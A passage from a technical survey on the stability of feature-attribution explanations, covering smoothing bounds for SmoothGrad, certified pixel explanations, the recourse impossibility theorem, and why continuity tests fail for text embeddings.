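Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe the problem geometrically. Images with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient points at right angles to it. Where a contour line bends sharply, the uphill direction changes within a few steps along the line, even though the altitude stays the same. An attacker can move an image along a similar bend in the surface, which turns the gradient while keeping the output constant.

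The maximum curvature of the surface limits how fast the gradient can turn. At the kink of a ReLU the curvature is infinite, so there is no limit. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace the ReLU with the softplus function:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ gives almost the same function as a ReLU, and a small $\beta$ gives a wide, gentle bend. The bound on the change in the explanation is proportional to $\beta$.

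Replacing the units also changes the model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured the effect on ResNet50, an image classifier, using a dataset with ten classes. They scaled each gradient map to length 1 and searched for the input change that moved it furthest, with a penalty for changes in the output. The score is 0 if the map did not move, and at most about 2. With ordinary ReLUs, the score was 0.61 and the accuracy 77%. Smoothing the units after training reduced the score to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Networks trained with smooth units from the start had a score of 0.10 and an accuracy of 75%.

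### The bound for SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad leaves the model as it is and averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. The simplest function with a kink, $f(x)=|x|$, shows what this achieves. Its gradient is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over infinitely many copies is the probability that a copy lands to the right of zero minus the probability that it lands to the left:

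$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=2\,\Phi(x/\sigma)-1$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Smoothing turns the jump into an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero, where its slope is $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $0.80/\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.1$, moving the input from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the plain gradient by 2, which is 100 times the change in the input. SmoothGrad goes from about −0.08 to 0.08, which is about 8 times the change in the input.

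A similar bound holds for any model whose gradient $h$ never exceeds a length of $G$. SmoothGrad averages $h(y)$ over noisy copies $y$, with weights from a Gaussian density $p_\sigma$ centred on $x$:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\int h(y)\,p_\sigma(y-x)\,dy$$

When $x$ moves, the values $h(y)$ stay the same and only the weights change. It therefore does not matter that $h$ jumps, because only the density has to be differentiated. For a move in the direction of a unit vector $u$, this gives

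$$\partial_u\,\mathrm{SG}(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\sigma Z)\,(u\cdot Z)\big]$$

where $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The length of $h$ is at most $G$, and $u\cdot Z$ is a standard normal variable, whose average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Hence

$$\|\partial_u\,\mathrm{SG}(x)\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{G}{\sigma}\approx 0.80\,\frac{G}{\sigma}$$

The function $|x|$ has $G=1$ and reaches this limit exactly, so no smaller constant can hold for all models.

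*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller constant, $G/(2\sigma)$. (The lead author is Sushant Agarwal, not the Chirag Agarwal who led the work on relative stability.) The paper defines both symbols as above, with $G$ bounding the ordinary length of the gradient and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in each feature. But its constant would limit the slope for $|x|$ to $0.50/\sigma$, and the true slope is $0.80/\sigma$. Slightly rounding the tip of $|x|$ to make it differentiable everywhere would not remove the discrepancy.

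The error is in one step of the proof, which equates the total absolute difference between two probability densities with their total variation distance, when the difference is actually twice that distance. With the missing factor of 2 restored, the same argument gives $G/\sigma$, which is correct but slightly looser than necessary. The paper's main conclusion, that SmoothGrad satisfies the Lipschitz condition, still holds.

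They also extend the guarantee to a method that only queries the model. C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. It draws Gaussian copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, and fits an unweighted linear model to the outputs. With enough copies, the two methods give the same attribution for each feature $i$:

$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i,f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy of $x$. Ordinary LIME is not covered, because it hides features with masks and weights the results.

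All of this applies to the average over infinitely many copies. For the function $|x|$ near zero, each copy has a gradient of −1 or 1, so an average over 50 copies has a standard error of about 0.14. That is almost as large as the true difference of 0.16 between the smoothed gradients at −0.01 and 0.01. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments with small networks on tables about bankruptcies and online shopping, SmoothGrad's explanations became stable after about 200 copies, and C-LIME needed more. They compared the two methods only with each other, not with the plain gradient, so it is unclear how much of the stability came from smoothing. The noise was also as large as each column's standard deviation, so each explanation averaged the model's behaviour over a large part of the data.

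### Methods that remove features

Occlusion, SHAP and similar methods don't use gradients, so a kink in the model doesn't necessarily make their explanations jump. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that these explanations are stable if the model's output is Lipschitz continuous with some constant $L$. This condition is enough when the method replaces removed features with fixed baseline values, or with values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining features.

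The proof starts with the model's prediction on a masked input, which can change at most $L$ times as much as the input does. A feature's Shapley value is an average of differences between two such predictions, so it can change at most $2L$ times as much. Combining all $d$ features gives

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The same bound holds for leaving out one feature at a time. It is half as large for RISE, which scores a feature by the model's average output over the random masks that leave it visible.

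The function $|x|$ satisfies the theorem's condition with $L=1$, although its gradient jumps. Occlusion with a baseline of zero gives the attribution $|x|-0=|x|$, which never changes faster than the input. ReLU networks also satisfy the condition, because their output has kinks but no jumps. Random forests do not, because their output jumps at thresholds. The theorem therefore does not cover the housing records or the security classifiers in the earlier experiments.

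Some versions of SHAP instead draw the values of the hidden features from a distribution that depends on the visible ones. For these versions, Lin and colleagues also assume that the output never exceeds some size $B$, and that the distribution of the hidden features changes at a rate of at most $M$ as the visible ones change. The bound then has $L+2BM$ in place of $L$.

The extra term can be large when features are strongly correlated. For two standardised columns with a joint Gaussian distribution, their formula gives $M\approx0.58$ at a correlation of 0.5 and $M\approx5$ at a correlation of 0.99. If the output is a probability, so that $B=1$, the extra term grows from about 1.2 to about 10. At a correlation of 0.99, the visible column almost determines the hidden one, so a small change in the visible column shifts the likely values of the hidden one.

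These guarantees are consistent with the 2018 experiments, in which LIME and SHAP did badly. The theorem assumes exact averages over the masks, so it leaves out sampling noise, and the constant for LIME depends on its settings. The bound also grows with the number of features, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is often far too loose. Still, it suggests that lowering $L$ could make explanations more stable. When Lin and colleagues trained networks on a table about wine and on MNIST with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that encourages a smaller $L$, the Shapley values became more stable.

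### Certificates for single pixels

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate guarantee for each pixel, so users can see which pixels they can rely on. A bound on the whole map does not show this. The method sets pixels in the top K% of a map to 1 and the rest to 0. It makes 100 noisy copies of the image, explains each one, and counts how often each pixel is in the top K%. If the counts show, with high statistical confidence, that a pixel would get the same value in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, the method certifies that pixel. Otherwise it abstains on that pixel.

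The guarantee works because a small shift of the image changes the distribution of its noisy copies only a little. If a pixel gets the same value with a probability of at least $\tau$, its majority value cannot change for any shift shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is 0.10. It limits the length of the whole change, so it is much stricter than the 2017 attack's limit of 8 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8 brightness levels out of 255 produces a change of length about 12, which is 120 times the radius. A change of one brightness level stays within the radius only if it affects no more than 650 of the image's 150,528 values.

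Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. For maps at the input-pixel level, RISE received the most certificates, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses fixed rules to pass the output score back through the network's layers. The other backward-pass methods, including gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients, received almost none.

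Some of the most stable maps were uninformative. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient saliency at the last layer of ResNet-18 instead of the input, they could certify many more pixels, but the maps were nearly constant grids. To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, they put four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and generated an explanation for one class. The gradient maps located the correct image no better than chance. RISE and LRP produced many certified pixels and located the correct image well, though Anani and colleagues did not test LRP on the one transformer among the five classifiers.

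The certificates apply to the majority vote over noisy copies, so they do not guarantee that the original method's map for the original photograph is stable.

### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a method, ERIG, that smooths the explanation without adding noise. Like Integrated Gradients, it moves in a straight line from a baseline to the input. At each step it takes the change in the model's output and divides it among the pixels, using weights that depend on the squared gradients $g_i^2$:

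$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

The higher the temperature $\tau$ (unrelated to the threshold in the certificates), the more evenly the method divides the change among pixels. If two pixels have gradients of 1 and 2, the second gets almost everything at $\tau=0.3$. The shares are 27% and 73% at $\tau=3$, and 48% and 52% at $\tau=30$.

Myana and colleagues split the instability into two parts. One comes from changes in the model's output along the line, and their bound on it does not depend on the temperature. The other comes from changes in the weights, and its bound is proportional to $1/\tau$. The proof assumes that the gradient itself satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which is not true of ReLU networks.

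They then attacked the explanations of six image classifiers by searching for small changes to the image that altered the map but not the predicted class. On average, ERIG was about 90 times as stable as the next-best method, but the attack covered only two other methods, Integrated Gradients and IDGI, a variant that weights the pixels directly by their squared gradients. The average also combines three measures, two of which depend on the scale of the attributions, so a method that produces smaller numbers scores as more stable. On the third measure, which uses relative changes, the improvement is still large, ranging from about 4 times for MobileNetV4 to 63 times for ResNet101, with an average of about 22. The experiment also shows that Integrated Gradients remains easy to attack on much newer networks than the one from 2017.

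Part of the stability comes from discarding information. Squaring the gradients removes their signs, so at any one step all pixels receive credit in the same direction, even those that count against the predicted class. When Myana and colleagues restored the signs, the maps matched object outlines better, but their instability under random changes rose by a factor of 2 to 7 on two networks and by one to two orders of magnitude on the other four.

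### Stability from training

*SmoothGrad* reported in 2017 that adding noise to the training images also made saliency maps look cleaner, and that combining this with averaging over noise worked best. In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues showed that a higher learning rate alone can make gradients more stable. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. With large steps, training cannot settle where the error rises steeply on all sides, so it ends up where the error is less sensitive to the weights. Under several assumptions, they prove that such networks also tend to have less curvature with respect to the input, so their gradients change less when the input changes.

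For ResNet50, the sensitivity score fell from 0.61 to 0.10, which corresponds to the map turning by about 6 degrees instead of 36 (ignoring the penalty for changes in the output). Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Penalizing the input gradients directly gave a score of 0.11 and an accuracy of 84%, but training took about four times as long.

The improvement often does not carry over to attention-based explanations. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention layers compute weights that determine how much information to take from each patch. Some explanation methods use these weights as importance scores. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so one patch can gain weight only if others lose it.

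An attack can change such an explanation more when the weights can become more concentrated. With two patches, changing the weights from $(0.99, 0.01)$ to $(0.01, 0.99)$ moves them a distance of 1.39. If the weights can never be more uneven than 60 to 40, they can move at most 0.28. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove this relationship in terms of entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. High learning rates allow attention to become more concentrated, so the same training that stabilises the gradients can make the attention weights less stable.

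To check this, they replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1. High learning rates then made the attention-based explanations more stable too, although the result depended heavily on the activation function. This does not help with an existing transformer, because the new form of attention cannot reuse its trained weights. The experiments also used small datasets and networks trained from scratch, so they do not show what happens in large pretrained models.

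### What smoothing can hide

The objection that a stable explanation may conceal an unstable model also applies to smoothing. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the success of their attack to the network rather than to saliency, which correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image.

SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different model, one that averages the original's output over noisy copies of the input. For $|x|$ with $\sigma=0.1$, the true gradient at $x=0.05$ is 1, but SmoothGrad returns 0.38. Suppose a lending model's risk score is 1 for incomes between 0.50 and 0.51 and 0 for all others. With the same noise, the averaged model's score never exceeds 0.04. An auditor using SmoothGrad would see the gradient of that almost flat model and could miss the rule that decides some applications.

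*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, accepts this loss of local precision for clearer maps, arguing that averaging cancels the noise and keeps the main signal. Averaging can also introduce errors. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies have pixel values outside the valid range, where the model's behaviour means little, and estimates that they contribute up to 12.6% of the map. Clipping these values back into the range avoids the problem and preserves the bound on SmoothGrad, since the gradient at a clipped image still has length at most $G$.

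Myana and colleagues provide some evidence on how smoothing affects faithfulness. In an insertion test, they revealed the pixels of an image in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's confidence rose. They also measured how well each map overlapped with the outline people had marked around the object. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Classifier | Insertion: Integrated Gradients | Insertion: SmoothGrad | Overlap: Integrated Gradients | Overlap: SmoothGrad |
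|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.395 | 0.183 | 0.078 | 0.129 |
| EfficientNet | 0.359 | 0.252 | 0.064 | 0.101 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.169 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.136 |
| ViT-Base | 0.535 | 0.367 | 0.054 | 0.115 |
| EVA-02 | 0.561 | 0.385 | 0.053 | 0.104 |
| DeiT3 | 0.644 | 0.429 | 0.021 | 0.030 |

On all six classifiers, SmoothGrad matched the object better but was worse at identifying the pixels that raise the model's confidence. So a map can look more sensible to a person but reflect the model less accurately. Smoothing may not explain the whole gap, because SmoothGrad usually averages plain gradients, and the comparison did not include unsmoothed ones.

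ERIG avoided this loss, but despite its much greater stability, its average lead in faithfulness over the strongest competitor was only 0.44% across three tests that add or remove pixels. Faithfulness peaked at a temperature of about 3, while noise in the maps kept falling at higher temperatures. Tuning the method for low noise alone would therefore set the temperature too high.

Tests that remove pixels can also mislead. Anani and colleagues deleted the certified pixels in order of importance and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Among maps at the input, deleting the pixels certified for RISE and LRP caused the steepest drops, which suggests that those pixels affected the model's prediction. But deleting pixels from the last layer's gradient maps also caused steep drops, although those maps failed to locate the right object. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting pixels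 in a grid pattern disrupts the classifier regardless of where the object is.

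## When a continuous explanation cannot give useful advice

A method that returns the same attribution for every input is useless, yet it gets a perfect score on the local Lipschitz test, max-sensitivity, and comparisons of feature rankings.

For this reason Yeh and colleagues do not minimise sensitivity alone. They pair it with infidelity, a measure of faithfulness. It alters the input by a substantial random amount $I$ and checks how well the attribution predicts the change in the output:

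$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

For the model $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$, with $I$ equally likely to be 1 or −1, the gradient, 6, has an infidelity of 1, whereas an attribution that is always 0 has an infidelity of 37. The constant attribution is more stable but contains no information about the model.

*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) reports that attributions made of pure noise got perfect scores on max-sensitivity and on its average-case counterpart. By the definition of max-sensitivity, generating new noise for each altered copy of the input would give a bad score, so the perfect scores probably come from how the experiment or the software handled the noise.

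A useful explanation therefore has to change with the input to some extent, and how much depends on its purpose. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that if the purpose is to tell people how to change a decision, the necessary changes can make continuity impossible.

### Explanations as advice

Recourse means the changes people can make to their own features to alter a model's decision about them. Van Erven's (2022) talk on the theorem, *The Limits of Explainable Machine Learning*, gives the example of an applicant with an income of €35,000 who learns that the model would approve the loan at €40,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the nearest input that would get the desired decision. Subtracting the actual input from the counterfactual leaves one number per feature, so the result is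 also an attribution. Its signs show the applicant which features to raise and which to lower.

Consumer protection rules require lenders to explain their refusals, partly so that applicants can improve their chances. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) reports that many companies comply by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Such a list can consist of features that the applicant cannot change to get a different decision.

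Such advice seems to require stability. If a second applicant earns €35,001 and is told that the loan requires an income of €45,000, the difference between the two applicants' advice looks arbitrary. Fokkema and colleagues ask whether a method can avoid such jumps and still give advice that works.

Recourse sensitivity is a very weak requirement on the advice an attribution gives. A person with features $x$ can move to any input $y$ within a distance $\delta$, their reach, possibly with restrictions such as a fixed age. The move satisfies them if its utility $u(x,y)$ is at least $\tau$. The utility could be the model's score at $y$, for someone who wants a positive decision, or the increase $f(y)-f(x)$, for someone who wants a better credit score. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever a satisfactory input is within reach, it points in a direction that leads to one. Any such direction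 will do, and the attribution can have any nonzero length. If no direction works, the attribution can be anything.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any reach $\delta>0$ and any threshold $\tau$, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both continuous and recourse sensitive. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A constant attribution is continuous, and the nearest counterfactual is always recourse sensitive.

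The theorem has three conditions:

- The utility depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move.
- There is an output $z_1$ that leaves the person dissatisfied, and an output $z_2$ such that moving from $z_1$ to $z_2$ would satisfy them.
- The input space contains a straight line segment longer than $\delta$, along which people are free to move.

An ordinary classifier with unrestricted numerical features meets all three conditions if people want the positive class. The theorem assumes only continuity, not the stricter Lipschitz condition, which makes it stronger because an attribution that jumps fails both.

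### Why the advice has to jump

The model $f(x)=x^2$ is enough to produce the conflict. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move by at most 2. Moving right by the full distance changes the output by

$$(x+2)^2-x^2=4x+4$$

which is at least 1 if $x\ge-\tfrac34$. Further to the left, no smaller step to the right works either. By symmetry, moving left works for everyone up to $x=\tfrac34$.

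The attribution must therefore be negative to the left of $-\tfrac34$ and positive to the right of $\tfrac34$. A continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero, so the attribution must be zero somewhere between these two points. Everyone in that interval can succeed by moving in either direction, but an attribution of zero recommends neither.

The proof of the general theorem uses a valley with a flat floor instead of the parabola. The output is $z_1$ up to a distance of $\tfrac34\delta$ from the centre and $z_2$ beyond $\tfrac78\delta$, and it changes linearly in between. For inputs with many features, the same valley runs across the line segment in the third condition.

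The conflict in the parabola disappears if people can move by only $\tfrac12$. Moving right then works from $x=\tfrac34$ upward, and moving left works up to $x=-\tfrac34$. Nobody in between can raise the output by 1, so the attribution can pass through zero there without depriving anyone of useful advice. For models with a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues work out exactly when a continuous solution exists. If nobody is satisfied from the start, the conflict arises when an interval where moving left works partly overlaps an interval where moving right works. If one interval lies entirely inside the other, the method can recommend the direction that works throughout the larger one.

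SmoothGrad, which is always continuous, gives $2x$ for the parabola, so with a reach of 2 it fails only at $x=0$. However, two people at −0.001 and 0.001 get attributions of −0.002 and 0.002. These are almost equal, but following them would move the two people in opposite directions. The attribution stays continuous because it shrinks to zero before changing direction, but a person who looks only at the direction still sees a jump.

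Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure in images. They made 53 grey-scale profile pictures and a model that accepts a picture if the person stands out from the background. The model's score is the square of the difference in average brightness between the two. In one rejected picture, the person and the background were equally bright. Darkening the background would have got the picture accepted, but none of the methods tested indicated this. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and one version of LIME gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP gave all pixels a slightly negative score, and a second version of LIME gave them all a large positive one. Following either of these would change the whole picture evenly and leave the contrast as it was.

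### The nearest way out of a circle

Counterfactual explanations have the opposite problem, since they always give usable advice but can jump. Imagine a model with two features that rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and accepts everyone else. The shortest way out leads directly away from the centre, so the advice is

$$\phi(x)=\frac{x}{\|x\|}-x$$

Someone at $(0.01,0)$ should move right by 0.99, and someone at $(-0.01,0)$ should move left by 0.99. They are 0.02 apart and their advice differs by 1.98, a ratio of 99. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near. Whichever point the method picks, some people just beside the centre are told to move in other directions, so no choice makes the explanation continuous.

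Whether another method could do better depends on how far people can move. If they can move a distance of 2 or more, a method can tell everyone to move right, because no straight path out of the circle is longer than 2. This constant explanation is both continuous and recourse sensitive here. But recourse sensitivity does not require the move to be short, and this is poor advice for a person at $(-0.99,0)$, who would travel 1.99 to the right when the edge is 0.01 to the left.

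No continuous method works when the reach is between 1 and 2. People close to the edge cannot reach the far side of the circle, so their advice must never point straight back through the centre. If we draw the advice as arrows, the arrow must therefore make one full turn as we go round the edge. By a topological argument, a continuous field of such arrows must have length zero somewhere inside the circle, even though everyone inside can get out.

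### Ways around the theorem

The conflict disappears for models where every rejected person has a single nearest accepted point. This holds if the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two accepted points never leaves it. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual is then both continuous and recourse sensitive. Linear classifiers meet this condition, and so does the circle if the model accepts people inside it and rejects those outside. The advice also satisfies the Lipschitz condition with $L=1$, by a general property of nearest points in convex sets.

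Fokkema and colleagues extend the result to some models without a convex accepted region, but one of their examples shows that continuous advice can still differ sharply between similar people. The model is $f(x)=e^{b\|x\|}$, and people want to double its output. For $b=1$, the nearest solution is to move 0.69 directly away from the origin. At the origin all directions are equally good, so they remove that point from the input space. The advice is now continuous at every remaining point, but people at $(0.01,0)$ and $(-0.01,0)$ still get opposite recommendations, which differ by about 69 times the distance between the two people. A continuity criterion that bounds the rate of change would reject this explanation.

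Restricting models in this way is also impractical. Fokkema and colleagues point out that adding a single quadratic feature to a linear model can bring the conflict back.

Another option is to use the nearest counterfactual and accept that it sometimes jumps. In binary classification without restrictions on how people can move, the points with more than one nearest solution have zero volume, so hardly anyone would be at exactly such a point. Fokkema and colleagues find this argument unsatisfactory because a jump affects everyone near it. In the circle, the advice jumps only at the centre, but any two people close to the centre on opposite sides get conflicting advice. There can also be many jumps. If a model accepted only incomes close to a multiple of £1,000, the advice would switch direction in the middle of every gap, and every applicant would be within £500 of a switch. Still, if they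 had to give up one of the two properties, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, because the explanation is meant to help people change the decision.

A more promising option is to give people several recommendations. For the parabola, the explanation could name the nearest solution on each side:

$$S(x)=\left\{-x-\sqrt{x^2+1},\;\;-x+\sqrt{x^2+1}\right\}$$

At $x=0$ the two options are to move left by 1 or right by 1. At $x=-0.75$ they are to move left by 0.5 or right by 2. Both distances change gradually, so the set of options is continuous. This continuity depends on including options beyond a person's reach. If the method lists only options within a distance of 2, the option on the right disappears when $x$ falls below $-0.75$, and the set is no longer continuous.

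*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) develops a stability test for such sets. If two inputs are close, the distance between their sets of counterfactuals must be proportionally small. The paper defines two ways to measure this distance, and both reduce to the ordinary distance between two points when each set has a single member. The same test therefore applies whether a method returns one counterfactual or many.

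Van Erven also suggests randomised explanations. For the parabola, the probability of recommending a move to the right could rise steadily from 0 at $x=-\tfrac34$ to 1 at $x=\tfrac34$. Everyone would get advice that works, and the probabilities would change continuously. But a person who asked twice with the same input could get opposite answers.

Finally, the explanation could use more abstract features in which the model is linear. If $z=x^2$, the advice for the parabola is always to raise $z$. People still have to work out whether to raise or lower $x$.

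### Advice and description

The theorem is about advice and does not show that continuous attributions describe models badly. In another example from Fokkema and colleagues, the model is $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$, which peaks at $x=0$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the attribution $f(x)-1$, which correctly describes how much lower the output is at $x$ than at the baseline. Suppose people can move by at most 2 and want to reduce the output by a factor of at least $e$, or about 2.7. From any $x$ above $\tfrac34$, only moving right works. But the attribution is negative, so anyone who reads it as a direction will move left, towards the peak.

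Likewise, the gradient of $x^2$ at zero is zero, which correctly describes the slope but doesn't help a person who wants a higher score. The theorem is therefore not a reason to avoid testing the continuity of explanations meant for engineers or auditors. Explanations meant as advice, however, may do poorly on such a test just because the best action differs between two neighbouring inputs.

The theorem also shows only that problematic models exist. Fokkema and colleagues expect to find them among most kinds of model used in practice, including decision trees and neural networks, because even a simple curve in one feature can cause the conflict. They argue this from the shape of the functions and do not measure how many trained models have the problem or how many people it affects.

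Fokkema's dissertation, *Mathematical foundations of explainable AI and advances in bandit optimisation* (2026), restates the theorem and adds that recourse can also fail because people who follow counterfactual explanations change the population the model applies to. This can make the model less accurate and eventually invalidate the explanations.

Even advice that varies smoothly from person to person can fail if it leaves no margin for error. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proves that the successful action requiring the least effort can stop working after an arbitrarily small change in the person's features. In the circle, someone at $(0.50,0)$ should move right by 0.50, exactly to the edge. If their true position is $(0.49,0)$, the same step leaves them at 0.99, where the model still rejects them. Aiming slightly beyond the boundary fixes this. It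 takes more effort, but it works whether or not the explanation is continuous.

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all of them can be both faithful to each trained model and stable when the developer retrains the model.

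## Why the test does not carry over to text

The tests for tables and images require an input that can change by a small amount. An income can rise by a pound, or a pixel can become slightly brighter, and the result is still a valid input. Text changes only in discrete steps, such as replacing one word with another. This affects every part of the local Lipschitz test: the neighbourhood it searches, the distance it divides by, and the subtraction of one explanation from the other.

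### Texts are isolated points

The formal definition behind the local Lipschitz test allows each input $x_0$ its own constant $L$ and its own radius $\delta$, which can be as small as necessary. This makes the definition trivial to satisfy for text. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, points out that a model has a finite vocabulary, a different embedding for every token, and in practice a maximum input length. There are therefore finitely many possible texts, and any two different texts are at least some distance $m > 0$ apart. If $\delta$ is smaller than $m$, the only text within the radius is $x_0$ itself, so the condition holds with $L=0$, even for a method that gives each text its own fixed list of random numbers.

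Even the stricter condition, with one $L$ for all inputs, holds for texts of a fixed length. There are finitely many pairs of such texts, so one pair has the largest ratio, and that ratio can serve as $L$. For the one-variable model with a bend, by contrast, no $L$ was large enough for gradient saliency. With text, only the size of $L$ is informative.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched within a fixed radius of 0.1. If that radius is smaller than $m$, there are no neighbours to compare, so the ratio cannot be computed. If it is larger, the number of words within it depends on the scale of the embedding, which is arbitrary. For example, multiplying all embeddings by ten and adjusting the next layer to compensate leaves every output the same, but a ball of radius 0.1 that used to contain thirty words may now contain none.

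For this reason, the radii in published experiments are hard to compare. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, trained text classifiers to keep their predictions within a radius of 0.001 or 0.01, in an embedding about 3.17 across. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, trained an embedding in which the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" were all within 0.0003 of it. A radius of 0.001 covers all 50 words in the second embedding, but is only about one three-thousandth of the width of the first.

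The length of the text can also affect the result. If an analyst represents a text by the average of its word embeddings, swapping one word in a text of $T$ words moves the average by only $1/T$ of the distance between the two words. If the same swap changes the attributions equally in a 10-word review and a 200-word review, the ratio of the change in attributions to the change in input is 20 times as high for the longer review. Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, prove a similar result for TF-IDF, which represents a document by its word frequencies and gives rare words more weight. Their bound on the change in the representation is inversely proportional to the document's length, provided that no single word becomes more frequent as the document grows. If the analyst joins the embeddings end to end instead, a swap moves the representation by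 the same distance at any length.

### Why existing texts are poor neighbours

Category columns in tables have the same gaps as text, which is why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared the COMPAS records only with each other.

That solution is reasonable for a small table. Ten yes-or-no columns allow only 1,024 records, so most of 600 defendants are likely to have a close neighbour. Texts are spread much more thinly. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Reviews in the IMDB collection, a common test set of film reviews, average about 220 words, and two of them will almost never differ by a single word unless one is a copy of the other or both follow a template. A sample-based neighbourhood is therefore empty for most texts, and somebody has to write or generate the neighbours.

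### Vectors that match no text

The test can instead treat the embeddings as the input. An analyst can change embeddings by any amount, so the ball is no longer empty, but most of the points in it do not correspond to any text.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska distinguish between two neighbourhoods. The continuous one contains every vector within a distance $\epsilon$ of the embedded text. The discrete one keeps only the vectors that are embeddings of real words:

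$$D\text{-}Ball_\epsilon(x)=\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{V})^l\cap Ball_\epsilon(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $\mathcal{E}$ the embedding and $l$ the number of words. The argument concerns predictions. If a classifier gives the same label throughout the continuous ball, it gives that label to every text in the ball, but the converse is false. A tiny region with the wrong label can make a large ball impossible to certify, even if the region contains no word and all the real words in the ball are harmless replacements.

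The same logic applies to explanations. The worst ratio among real texts can't exceed the worst ratio in the whole ball, so a low score for the ball means a low score for the texts inside it. A high score is ambiguous, because the worst neighbour may be a vector that doesn't correspond to any text.

The test can give a misleadingly high score, as a small invented example shows. Suppose each word has a one-number embedding, with values 0, 1, 2 and so on. One model outputs $x$ and another outputs $x+\sin(2\pi x)$. The sine is zero at every whole number, so the two models agree on every word. The gradient of the first model is always 1, but the gradient of the second is about 7.3 at $x=0$ and −5.3 at $x=0.5$, a change of 12.6 over a distance of 0.5, or a ratio of about 25. The second model would therefore score as seriously unstable, although no word lies at 0.5 and the model's gradient is the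 same at every word.

Harbecke raises this objection to all gradient explanations of text, stable or not. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but a small enough neighbourhood of an embedded text contains no other text, so the gradient is based on inputs the model never has to process. Harbecke contrasts this with images, which still make sense after a small change.

Digital images are technically discrete too, because each pixel takes one of 256 values. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) counts pixels as discrete data for this reason. But the steps are so fine that images still differ greatly from text. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of up to 0.1 leaves 51 possible values for a pixel in the middle of the range, and an analyst can round any point in the neighbourhood to a valid picture that looks the same. Rounding an embedding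 to the nearest word may produce a different sentence or return the original one.

Harbecke allows that a model's behaviour between texts sometimes indicates how it behaves from one text to the next, especially if training has made the model smooth. Anyone relying on this has to check it for each model first.

### Near in the embedding, far in meaning

Even if the ball is limited to real words, those words may not be similar in meaning to the original. In an invented example, the embedding of "good" is $(1.0, 0.2)$, "bad" is $(1.1, 0.1)$ and "excellent" is $(2.0, 0.8)$. The distance from "good" to "bad" is 0.14, and from "good" to "excellent" it is 1.17. A ball of radius 0.5 around "good" therefore contains "bad" but not "excellent", and a ball of radius 0.1 contains neither. Any ball around "good" that is large enough to include "excellent" also includes "bad".

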